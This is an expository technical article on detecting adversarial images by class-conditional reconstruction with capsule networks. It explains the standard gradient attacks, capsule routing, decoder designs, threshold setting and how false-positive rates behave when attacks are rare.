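# Detecting adversarial images by reconstruction with capsule networks, and why the reconstructions transfer poorly between classifiers

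## Adversarial images and capsule networks

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, puts it in the wrong class. People see no change, or only some noise. One way to detect such images is to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal description of it, then compare the reconstruction with the input. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed this check for capsule networks, a kind of neural network that they had described in 2017.

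The first example is a handwritten 6. The capsule network classifies the original image correctly, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs a recognisable 6 from the numbers that the classifier computed for the class "6". An attacker then changes the pixels slightly so that the network classifies the image as a 1, although a person still sees a 6. The decoder now works from the numbers for the class "1", so its reconstruction looks like a 1 and differs from the input at many pixels. The detector measures the distance between the input and the reconstruction, and flags the input if that distance is above a threshold.

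The paper's appendix shows other attacked images whose reconstructions don't resemble any particular digit. This hardly matters for detection, since a shapeless reconstruction is also far from the input.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) extended this work in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, which uses the standard definitions. Suppose a classifier $f$ correctly assigns a clean image $x$ its label $y$, so $f(x) = y$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to produce $x' = x + \delta$, which is an adversarial example if $\delta$ is small and $f(x') \neq y$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack, such as turning a 6 into a "1", is harder because it must produce a particular wrong class $t$, so that $f(x') = t$.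 The distinction matters more when there are many similar classes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

Calling a perturbation small requires a way to measure its size. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), list three distances in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. They note that none of these is a perfect measure of what people perceive. Most of the attacks on capsule networks fix a bound $\epsilon$ and require the perturbation $\delta$ to satisfy $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, so every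 pixel may change, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

The bounds are large on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used $\epsilon = 0.25$ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a quarter of the range from black to white. They justified this on the grounds that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit easily. Qin and colleagues use 0.3. The noise in attacks on MNIST is therefore visible rather than "imperceptible", though human readers ignore it.

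A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters, and so can compute the gradient, which gives how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, and so usually attacks a substitute model and sends the resulting images to the real one. This works because adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. How much a black-box attacker knows varies between papers. Frosst and colleagues made their black-box images with an ordinary convolutional network. Qin and colleagues let the attacker know the target's architecture and train a new network with the same architecture, which puts the attacker in a stronger position.

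### The standard attacks

Four attacks recur throughout this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss $J$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many such steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value after each step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also takes small steps and projects the result back into the permitted region, but it starts from random points. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no preset bound and looks for the smallest $L_2$ perturbation that works. It optimises a misclassification term and a distance term together and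 uses binary search to find the balance between them, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes. An attacker can make FGSM, BIM or PGD targeted by taking steps that lower the loss for the target class.

PGD has lasted. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

None of these methods guarantees a misclassification, and Kurakin and colleagues use "adversarial image" for whatever the method produces, including images that the classifier still gets right. The attacks often succeed, though. With a single FGSM step at $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier on MNIST to 99.9%. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Iterating helps because the perturbation can be finer. On ImageNet, Kurakin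 and colleagues found that large FGSM steps destroy the content of the picture, while the iterative methods leave it intact and cause misclassification more often.

Goodfellow and colleagues used linearity to explain why such small changes are enough. If a unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, then shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $m = 0.1$, the output changes by 19.6, although no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. It is doubtful that this explanation is right for deep networks, though FGSM works whether or not it is. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity premise and found that a clean image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction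 than along a random one.

### How a capsule network arrives at a class

The usual image classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes the image through layers of small learned filters. Each unit outputs one number, roughly how strongly its feature is present at its place in the image. Many CNNs then apply max-pooling, which keeps the strongest of several neighbouring responses and discards its exact location. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) replaced the single number with a vector and max-pooling with a procedure called routing by agreement. A capsule is a group of units that outputs such a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a thing is present, and its direction describes properties of the thing, such as its position, size, slant or stroke thickness.

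Their MNIST network starts with an ordinary convolution of 256 filters, each 9 by 9 pixels. A second convolution produces the primary capsules, with 32 types on a 6 by 6 grid, for a total of 1,152 capsules that each output eight numbers. The output of primary capsule $i$ is $u_i$. One capsule might respond to a piece of curve at the lower left, and its eight numbers would then describe the curve's orientation.

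Each primary capsule then makes a prediction about each of the ten digit classes. The prediction, now usually called a vote, is a matrix times the capsule:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\, u_i.$$

The matrix $W_{ij}$ is learned during training and maps eight numbers to sixteen. It encodes how a part relates to a whole. For example, the shape and position of a curve can be used to predict the position and tilt of a 6 that contains it. Each image produces 11,520 votes, one for each pairing of the 1,152 primary capsules with the ten classes.

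The capsule for class $j$ takes a weighted sum of the votes addressed to it:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, \hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}.$$

The weights $c_{ij}$, called coupling coefficients, add up to 1 across the classes for each primary capsule. The scores $b_{ij}$ all start at zero, so every class initially gets an equal weight.

A squashing function then fixes the length of the sum:

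$$v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j \rVert^2}{1 + \lVert s_j \rVert^2} \, \frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j \rVert}.$$

This keeps the vector's direction and brings its length below 1. A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, and a length of 3 becomes 0.9. The result $v_j$ is the pose vector of class $j$.

Now comes the routing proper. The network compares each vote with the pose vector it helped to produce, by taking their scalar product, and adds the result to the score:

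$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i} \cdot v_j.$$

Then it recomputes the weights, the sums and the pose vectors. Votes gain weight if they point the same way as the overall result and lose weight if they point away from it. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds because they found that more rounds tend to overfit the training data. The network stores only the matrices and filters, and runs the loop afresh on every image. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) notes that the loop runs at test time as well as during training.

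To illustrate the effect, suppose there are two primary capsules and two classes, A and B, and each vote is a vector of two numbers. The votes for A are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which point in broadly the same direction. The votes for B are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which point in opposite directions.

All four coupling coefficients start at 0.5. For A the weighted sum is

$$s_A = 0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.4),$$

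with squared length 0.8. Squashing gives a vector of length $0.8/1.8 = 0.44$, namely $v_A \approx (0.40, 0.20)$. For B the votes cancel and $v_B$ is zero. The scalar product of each A vote with $v_A$ is about 0.40, and the scalar products for B are zero. So each primary capsule now has a score of 0.40 for A and 0 for B, and its coupling to A becomes $e^{0.40}/(e^{0.40} + 1) \approx 0.60$, leaving 0.40 for B.

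In the second iteration, the new weights increase the length of $v_A$ from 0.44 to 0.53, and a third iteration increases it to 0.61. B stays at zero throughout because its votes disagree, even though they are exactly as long as the votes for A.

The length of the pose vector $v_j$ is the score of class $j$. The network predicts the class with the longest pose vector, and that class's capsule is called the winning capsule. Unlike the outputs of most classifiers, these scores need not add up to 1, so two classes can score highly at once. Sabour and colleagues used this to read pairs of overlapping digits, with an error rate of 5.2% compared with 8.1% for a CNN.

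Training uses a separate margin loss for each class:

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\; 0.9 - \lVert v_k \rVert)^2 + 0.5\,(1 - T_k)\max(0,\; \lVert v_k \rVert - 0.1)^2.$$

Here $T_k$ is 1 if the digit $k$ is in the image and 0 otherwise. The loss pushes the length of the correct class's vector up to at least 0.9 and the length of every absent class's vector down to 0.1 or less. Going past those thresholds doesn't reduce the loss further. If A were the right answer in the small case, its length of 0.61 would add about 0.08 to the loss and B would add nothing. The factor 0.5 reduces the weight of the absent classes, because nine of the ten classes are absent from a typical image and at full weight their terms would shrink all the vectors early in training.

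In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) then gave each capsule a four-by-four pose matrix and a separate number for whether the thing it represents is present, so vector length was no longer needed to indicate presence. Their routing uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm to fit clusters to the votes, and a capsule becomes active when it receives a tight cluster. The reconstruction detectors of Frosst and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues use the earlier vector capsules.

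### The decoder's original purpose

Sabour and colleagues added the decoder to their 2017 network for reasons unrelated to attacks. It was a regulariser, an extra training term that discourages solutions that fit the labels but generalise badly. Training on class labels alone does little to make a pose vector record how a digit was written. So during training they set every class capsule except the correct one to zero, fed the result to a small fully connected network, and penalised the squared difference between that network's output and the input image. They multiplied this penalty by 0.0005 so that it would not dominate the margin loss.

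On MNIST, adding the decoder to a network with three rounds of routing reduced the test error from 0.35% to 0.25%, averaged over three training runs. The gain is real but small, at ten fewer errors per ten thousand images. Without the decoder, three rounds of routing were no better than one (0.35% against 0.34%). Any benefit from routing on this dataset therefore appeared only when the pose vectors had to carry enough information to redraw the digit.

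Pose vectors do carry information about how a digit is drawn. Sabour and colleagues changed one of the sixteen numbers in a pose vector at a time, by up to 0.25 in either direction, and decoded the result. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled stroke thickness or skew, and some were specific to a class, such as the size of the loop of a 6.

Their examples also contain a hint of the later detector. In one, the network mistook a 5 for a 3. Decoding the capsule for "5" gives a 5, and decoding the capsule for "3" gives a 3, so when the network is wrong, decoding the predicted class's capsule gives an image of the wrong digit. The handwriting in this example is ambiguous enough for both images to be plausible. When an attack makes the network classify a 6 as a 1, however, the reconstruction clearly differs from the input. Frosst and colleagues kept the same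 decoder but used the capsule for the predicted class instead of the correct class, which is unknown at test time. They also added decoders to ordinary CNNs for comparison.

### Why capsules were a candidate for resisting attacks

Around 2018, some researchers hoped that capsule networks would be inherently harder to fool. One reason was that Sabour and colleagues had shown in 2015 that adversarial images exist even for untrained networks with random weights. Frosst and colleagues took this to mean that the fault lies in the convolutional architecture rather than in what the network learns, which would make a different architecture worth trying. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, give the vaguer reason that capsules are more biologically inspired.

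The more specific reason is that a class capsule responds strongly only when many votes, each sixteen numbers long, are close together, which chance disturbances rarely cause. A unit in an ordinary network compares one incoming vector with one set of weights, so many tiny changes can add up to a large response. To fool a capsule network, an attacker would seemingly have to fake a whole set of consistent parts, and the image might well start to look like the other digit. Hinton and colleagues stressed the comparison among votes as the important difference from standard networks, though they did not derive any robustness from it.

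Capsules had also done well in a test of robustness to small geometric distortions. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a CNN on digits that were shifted but not otherwise distorted, stopped training both at about 99.2% accuracy, and tested them on digits with small random rotations, stretches and skews. The capsule network classified 79% correctly and the CNN 66%. This is decent evidence that the pose vectors track shape, but only weak evidence about resistance to attacks, since nobody had chosen the distortions to cause errors.

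The argument from agreement also has a gap, because the votes are not independent. In the MNIST network, each primary capsule covers a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, more than a third of the image, and a pixel near the centre is an input to all 1,152 capsules. Every step of the routing is also differentiable, so a white-box attacker can compute which pixel changes would shift the votes together.

Early measurements only partly supported the hypothesis. Hinton and colleagues found that their capsule network was much more resistant than a CNN to white-box FGSM and BIM attacks, but not noticeably more resistant to black-box adversarial images. Frosst and colleagues set out to address this shortcoming by using the network's existing decoder to detect adversarial images.

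## Choosing the representation and training the decoder

Several groups had tried reconstruction as a defence before Frosst and colleagues used a capsule network's decoder to detect adversarial images. These earlier systems used only the image, not a classifier's internal activations.

### Reconstructing from the image alone

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder $e$ turns an image $x$ into a simpler hidden description and a decoder $d$ reconstructs the image from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert$ on normal images only. Meng and Chen assumed that natural images of one kind, such as digits, fill only a thin region, the "manifold", of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial images mostly lie outside it. The autoencoder should reconstruct images inside this region well and other images badly,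 so a large error suggests that an image is adversarial.

An attacked image close to the region may still have a small reconstruction error, so MagNet also compares the classifier's output probabilities for the image and its reconstruction. These can differ a lot even when the pixels hardly do. If the image passes both checks, MagNet gives the classifier the reconstruction instead, in the hope that the copying has removed the perturbation. MagNet uses only the classifier's final output, so an engineer can add it to an existing classifier without retraining. In the same year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) showed that attacks could still defeat it.

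An encoder is itself a neural network, and an attacker can fool it too. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, did without one. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ turns a short vector $z$ into an image while a second network learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. After training, the generator can produce many different digits but should be poor at producing adversarial noise. To process an image $x$, Defense-GAN searches for the vector whose image is nearest to it:

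$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2.$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$, and the remaining distance also serves as a detection score. The search uses gradient descent from several random starting points, since a single run can get stuck at a poor match. The main experiments used ten starting points with 200 steps each, or 2,000 steps per image. More restarts helped a great deal, but more steps helped only up to a point, after which accuracy on attacked images fell because a very close match to the input also reproduces some of the noise.

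Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, raised two objections to designs of this kind. Many adversarial images look like normal data to people, so moving them towards normal data may not change much. And the classifier that receives the cleaned image is as easy to fool as before. They removed the separate classifier altogether and trained ten generative models, one for each digit, each on images of that digit only. The models are variational autoencoders, which learn to generate images from a latent vector $z$ and also give a lower bound on how probable an image is. For a new image, the system searches each class's model for the best latent vector and computes the score

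$$\ell_y^*(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G_y(z) - x \rVert_2^2 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z) \right] + C.$$

Here $G_y$ is the generator for class $y$, $\sigma$ and $C$ are constants, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a penalty on latent vectors that are unusual under the model. On clean images the distance term matters most, so the predicted class is roughly the one whose model reconstructs the image best.

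This worked well on MNIST. The system classified 99.0% of clean digits correctly, and the median $L_2$ perturbation needed to fool it was 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary CNN. But it required a lot of computation. For each class, the search tries 8,000 random latent vectors and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one, so ten digits require 80,000 trials and 500 steps per image. It also did not extend easily to harder pictures. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

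### What changes when the decoder uses the classifier's representation

The capsule detector also generates an image for a particular class, but Qin and colleagues point out that it classifies first and then generates, whereas Schott's system generates first and classifies from the result. One pass through the classifier gives a prediction and a set of pose vectors, and one pass through the decoder turns the winning pose vector into an image, so no search is needed. Frosst and colleagues write that the method adds no computational overhead to the classification, which is true, but the check still needs the decoder pass. In the MNIST network of Sabour and colleagues, the decoder has 1.4 million of the 8.2 million parameters.

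The more important difference is that the error from a capsule decoder tests the classifier's prediction. The attacked 6 from the earlier example, which the classifier labels as a 1, still looks like a 6. A good general autoencoder may therefore copy it accurately, and the small error then gives no sign that the label is wrong. A decoder that starts from the capsule for "1" receives only a description of a 1, so the error is small only if the image resembles a 1.

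Frosst and colleagues note that this removes the need to assume that adversarial images lie off the manifold. That assumption is doubtful, because Qin and colleagues cite work arguing that adversarial examples can exist within the data distribution. If they do, a detector that only estimates how typical an image is might miss them.

On clean MNIST images, Qin and colleagues found that reconstructions from the correct capsule had much smaller errors than those from the other capsules. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) later noted in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* that this is probably because training minimises the reconstruction error for only one capsule per image. The finding doesn't show whether an attacker can alter an image so that the wrong capsule reconstructs it well.

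Dropping the search also makes the detector easier to attack, and therefore easier to test fairly. The decoder is a differentiable network, so a white-box attacker can compute how each pixel affects the reconstruction error. With Defense-GAN, the attacker would have to trace gradients back through hundreds of search steps. Schott and colleagues admit that their own model might have an unfair advantage in evaluations because its gradients are hard to compute.

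### Three ways to feed the decoder

Frosst and colleagues, and later Qin and colleagues, compared three models that differ in how the classifier works and in which of its values the decoder receives.

In the first model, CapsNet, the decoder's input is the full list of pose vectors with every entry outside the winning capsule set to zero. This operation is masking. For ten digits with sixteen numbers each, the list has 160 entries, of which 144 are zero after masking. The zeros might look like a waste, since the detector could pass on just the sixteen numbers that remain. But the position of the nonzero block identifies the class. Write $v$ for the full list, $v_c$ for the pose vector of class $c$, and $m_c(v)$ for the list after masking everything except class $c$. If $W_1$ is the weight matrix of the decoder's first layer, then

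$$W_1\, m_c(v) = W_1^{(c)} v_c,$$

where $W_1^{(c)}$ contains only the columns of $W_1$ that belong to class $c$. So each class has its own first-layer weights, and the later layers are common to all classes. The same sixteen numbers can produce a 6 in one position and a 1 in another.

Qin and colleagues also tried the unmasked alternative, which gives the decoder only the winning vector. They took this approach from DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network.

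CNN+CR applies the same idea to a convolutional network. Its last hidden layer has one group of units for each class, and the sum of a group's activations is the score of that class. The winning group replaces the pose vector, and masking sets the other groups to zero. Many different sets of activations add up to the same score, so the activations in a group can also encode how the digit looks, much as the direction of a capsule's vector does.

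CNN+R is the same network without masking, so its decoder receives the whole layer. A small invented case shows why this matters. Suppose that there are only two classes, "6" and "1", with three units each. For a clean 6 the activations are

$$(2.0,\ 0.5,\ 1.5 \mid 1.1,\ 0.9,\ 1.6),$$

with scores of 4.0 for "6" and 3.6 for "1". An attack changes them slightly to

$$(1.9,\ 0.5,\ 1.4 \mid 1.2,\ 1.0,\ 1.7),$$

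and the scores become 3.8 and 3.9, so the prediction flips to "1". The decoder of CNN+R receives nearly the same six numbers as before, at a Euclidean distance of 0.22 from the clean ones, and will probably still draw a 6. The decoder of CNN+CR previously received $(2.0, 0.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0)$ and now receives $(0, 0, 0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.7)$, at a distance of 3.44. Its reconstruction has to change because the prediction has changed.

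Real attacks can change the activations much more than this, which also makes CNN+R's reconstructions worse. CNN+R can therefore work as a detector, but its error measures whether the layer as a whole still describes the image, without giving extra weight to the predicted class. Qin and colleagues included it to isolate the effect of class conditioning, which lowered the undetected rate in their attacks aimed at the detector.

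Comparing CNN+R with CNN+CR doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of masking. With ten classes and equal groups, the CNN+R decoder receives ten times as many usable numbers as the CNN+CR decoder. That alone could make CNN+R's reconstructions more faithful, for both attacked and clean images. Training a decoder on an equally small, unmasked representation would have separated the effect of size from the effect of masking.

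### Training the decoder

All three models use the same decoder design. Two fully connected hidden layers, of 512 and 1,024 units, apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The output layer has one unit for each pixel value and applies a sigmoid, which keeps every output between 0 and 1, the same range as the pixels. In full, for a decoder input $m$,

$$r = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_3\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 m + b_1) + b_2) + b_3\big).$$

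The classifier and the decoder train together. For the original capsule network, the total loss on an image $x$ with true class $y$ is

$$L = \sum_k L_k + 0.0005\, \lVert r(m_y(v)) - x \rVert_2^2,$$

where $L_k$ is the margin loss for class $k$. The reconstruction term is small. If the decoder were wrong by 0.2 at each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the term would be about 0.016, whereas a correct capsule of length zero adds 0.81 to the margin loss. Yet the term affects more than the decoder, because its gradient continues back into the classifier and shapes the pose vectors. MagNet's autoencoder, by contrast, leaves the classifier as it was. Joint training gives the decoder a richer description to work from, but the price is that nobody can add the detector to a finished classifier without further training.

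The formula uses $m_y$, the mask for the true class, whereas the detector in use applies $m_{f(x)}$, the mask for the predicted class. This difference helps detection because masking by the true class trains the decoder to draw only 1s from the capsule for "1". If training had used the predicted class, then whenever the classifier mistook a 6 for a 1, the decoder would have learned to draw a 6 from that capsule, which it must not do for an attacked image.

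The effect should be small once the classifier is accurate, because the two masks are then nearly always the same. The 2020 paper describes the reconstruction loss as acting on the winning capsule. None of the training images are adversarial, so the detector doesn't depend on a particular attack.

To make the comparison fair, Frosst and colleagues gave the three models equal numbers of parameters and trained them with the same optimiser for the same number of passes through the data. The comparison in the original capsule paper had been less even, with 35.4 million parameters in the CNN and 8.2 million in the capsule network. They did not search exhaustively for the best settings of each model, but picked settings that gave roughly equal accuracy. Qin and colleagues followed the same procedure and report these error rates on clean test images:

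| Dataset | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| SVHN | 10.7% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers. The capsule network is slightly worse than the CNNs at classifying SVHN images, so any advantage it has in detection there doesn't come from more accurate classification.

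Frosst and colleagues published the table's figures for the two CNNs a year earlier, but the other way round on all three datasets. On SVHN, for example, they reported 9.3% for CNN+R and 9.5% for the masked version. One of the two papers has probably swapped its columns. The differences are at most 0.2 percentage points, so the swap hardly affects the comparison.

### Background capsules and the cycle-consistency loss

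A digit on a black background is easy to reconstruct because describing the digit describes the whole image. In a photograph, the decoder must also reproduce the background, such as the wall behind a house number or the grass around a horse, and a class capsule is poorly suited to storing that information. In 2017, Sabour and colleagues observed that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, and they partly blamed the varied backgrounds of CIFAR-10 for their weaker results on that dataset.

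In 2020 Qin and colleagues added background capsules to the last layer. These belong to no class and play no part in the prediction. The decoder receives the winning class capsule and all the background capsules, with the other class capsules set to zero. The layer has 25 capsules, ten for the classes and 15 for the background. Each capsule holds four numbers for SVHN and eight for CIFAR-10.

The rest of the network grew too. The new decoder has fully connected layers of 1,024 and 16,384 units, followed by two deconvolution layers, which enlarge the image, and a final convolution that outputs the three colour channels. There are about 16.8 million weights between the two fully connected layers, twice the number of parameters in the whole 2017 network for MNIST. The check still needs no search, but the decoder is now a substantial addition. The capsule layer uses a single round of routing.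 In the original procedure, this leaves all the votes with their equal starting weights, so agreement between votes does not affect the weights.

Background capsules may make attacks harder to detect. On SVHN the decoder now receives 64 usable numbers. Four come from the winning class capsule, and the other 60 reach the decoder whatever the prediction is. If some of those 60 describe the shape of the digit, the decoder can redraw the original digit even when the classifier has chosen the wrong class, and the reconstruction error stays small. Something like this happens in one example from the paper, where the network classifies an attacked 4 as a 3 but classifies its own reconstruction from the "3" capsule as a 4. Qin and colleagues don't attribute this to the background capsules, but the capsules are a plausible cause.

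The cycle-consistency loss addresses such mismatches. During training, the network classifies the image, reconstructs it from the winning capsule, and then classifies the reconstruction. The loss penalises disagreement between the two classifications:

$$\ell_{cyc} = \ell_{net}\big(f(r(v_{f(x)})),\, f(x)\big).$$

Here $v_{f(x)}$ is the winning pose vector, $r$ is the decoder, and $\ell_{net}$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the required class. The decoder also receives the background capsules, which the notation omits. The loss is 0.01 if the network assigns the original prediction a probability of 0.99 when given the reconstruction, and 0.69 if that probability is 0.5. Qin and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.0005 and add it to the margin and reconstruction losses.

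The loss is meant to make reconstructions look more like typical members of the predicted class, so that the class capsule has to contribute something recognisable. It also allows a further check at test time of whether the image and its reconstruction receive the same label. MagNet had earlier used a similar check that compared output probabilities, but its reconstruction did not depend on the predicted class. The label check is useless on CIFAR-10 without the loss. When Qin and colleagues trained the same architecture without it, 33.46% of clean test images received a different label from their reconstructions, so the check would have flagged them as adversarial.

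It is harder to tell how much the loss improves the reconstructions. The network trained with it was better at detecting attacks designed to evade the detector, but it also had the additional check, which the comparison network lacked. The loss also uses the classifier to measure whether a reconstruction looks like its class, and adversarial images fool that same classifier. In principle, the decoder could lower the loss by adding faint patterns that affect the classifier's output but mean nothing to people. The reconstruction term discourages this by penalizing differences between the output and the input, but it doesn't rule it out.

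The additions did not lower accuracy on clean images. The 2020 network correctly classified 96.5% of clean SVHN images and 92.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The earlier CapsNet reached 89.3% on SVHN, but the 2020 network also has six convolutional layers beneath its capsules, so the gain may have nothing to do with the background capsules or the new loss.

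## Deciding when to flag an input

The decoder never copies an image perfectly, so even clean images have some reconstruction error. The detector therefore needs a threshold $\theta$ that separates ordinary errors from suspicious ones. For an input $x$ with predicted class $f(x)$, the error is

$$d(x) = \lVert r(v_{f(x)}) - x \rVert_2,$$

and the detector flags $x$ if $d(x) > \theta$.

### Setting the threshold from clean images

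Frosst and colleagues chose the threshold $\theta$ without using any attack. They reconstructed the clean images of a validation set, which the network does not train on, and set $\theta$ to the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors. The detector flags images with errors above $\theta$, so its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags, is 5% on the validation set. Qin and colleagues kept this rule in 2019.

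Suppose that the validation set has only twenty images, with these invented errors in increasing order:

1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8, 3.9, 4.1, 4.3, 4.6, 4.9, 5.4, 7.2.

Nineteen of twenty is 95%, so the threshold is the nineteenth value, 5.4. Only the image with an error of 7.2 is above it, perhaps a digit in unusual handwriting. Now suppose that five attacked images all fool the classifier and have errors of 3.4, 5.0, 6.1, 8.0 and 9.5. The detector catches three of them and misses two. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other:

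| Threshold | Clean images flagged | Attacked images missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.2 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 5 |
| 5.4 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| 4.6 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| 3.3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The percentile rule controls only the number of clean images flagged. The number of attacks missed depends on how far the errors of attacked images lie from those of clean ones, which nobody knows in advance for a new attack. The rule's benefit is that the threshold isn't fitted to one attack, which an adversary could avoid by using another. Frosst and colleagues plotted the errors of FGSM images next to those of clean images to motivate the method, but they set the threshold using only clean images.

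Twenty images are far too few. If new clean images come from the same source as the validation images, an expected 2/21 of them, or 9.5%, will have errors above the nineteenth of the twenty values, nearly double the intended rate. With 5,000 validation images, the expected rate is 5.0% and the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. A larger validation set doesn't help if the clean images change after the engineer has set the threshold. For example, a scanner that adds a grey cast to every digit could raise the errors of clean images, and with them the false positive rate.

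Some of the clean images that the detector flags are worth checking because the network misclassified them. On MNIST, Qin and colleagues' capsule network misclassified 0.6% of the clean test digits, but only 0.2% were both misclassified and unflagged. The detector therefore caught about two thirds of the network's mistakes on clean digits. If it flagged 5% of the clean test digits in total, roughly one flag in twelve was on a misclassified digit. These flags still count as false positives because nobody had attacked the images.

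### What 5% means when attacks are rare

Suppose a system receives a million images, of which 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches every attack. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 clean images, or 49,950. Only 1,000 of the 50,950 flags, about 2%, are correct. A person who spent 30 seconds on each flagged image would need about 425 hours to check them all.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 9,990 clean images, and the share of correct flags rises to 9.1%. At 0.1%, it flags 999 clean images, and half the flags are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share $D$ of the attacks and a share $F$ of the clean images, then

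$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

If a detector catches nearly all attacks and its false positive rate equals the share of inputs that are attacks, say 5%, only about half of its flags are correct. An experiment with equal numbers of clean and attacked images hides this problem, because about 95% of the flags would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates.

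Frosst and colleagues, and later Qin and colleagues, say that the right threshold depends on how likely an attack is, though neither paper tunes it. In the example, suppose that raising the threshold to cut the false positive rate from 5% to 1% lets 200 of the 1,000 attacks through. This avoids 39,960 false alarms, or about 200 for each missed attack, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than 200 false alarms. If 10,000 of the million inputs were attacks and a fifth of them got through, the change would avoid only about 20 false alarms per missed attack, and the lower threshold would be easier to justify.

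The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what the system does with a flagged image. 50,000 in a million may be tolerable if it only prompts the user to take another photograph, but probably not if it blocks a payment or stops a vehicle.

### Success rate and undetected rate

The threshold example assumed that every attack fooled the classifier, but many don't. Qin and colleagues therefore measure the attack and the detector separately. Take $N$ attacked images $x'_i$ with true labels $y_i$ and, for targeted attacks, target classes $t_i$. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The success rates of targeted and untargeted attacks are

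$$S_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) = t_i], \qquad S_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \neq y_i].$$

The undetected rates add the condition that the image passes the detector:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) = t_i \text{ and } d(x'_i) \le \theta],$$

$$R_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \neq y_i \text{ and } d(x'_i) \le \theta].$$

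Both rates are fractions of all attacked images, including those that fail to fool the classifier, so the undetected rate can never exceed the success rate.

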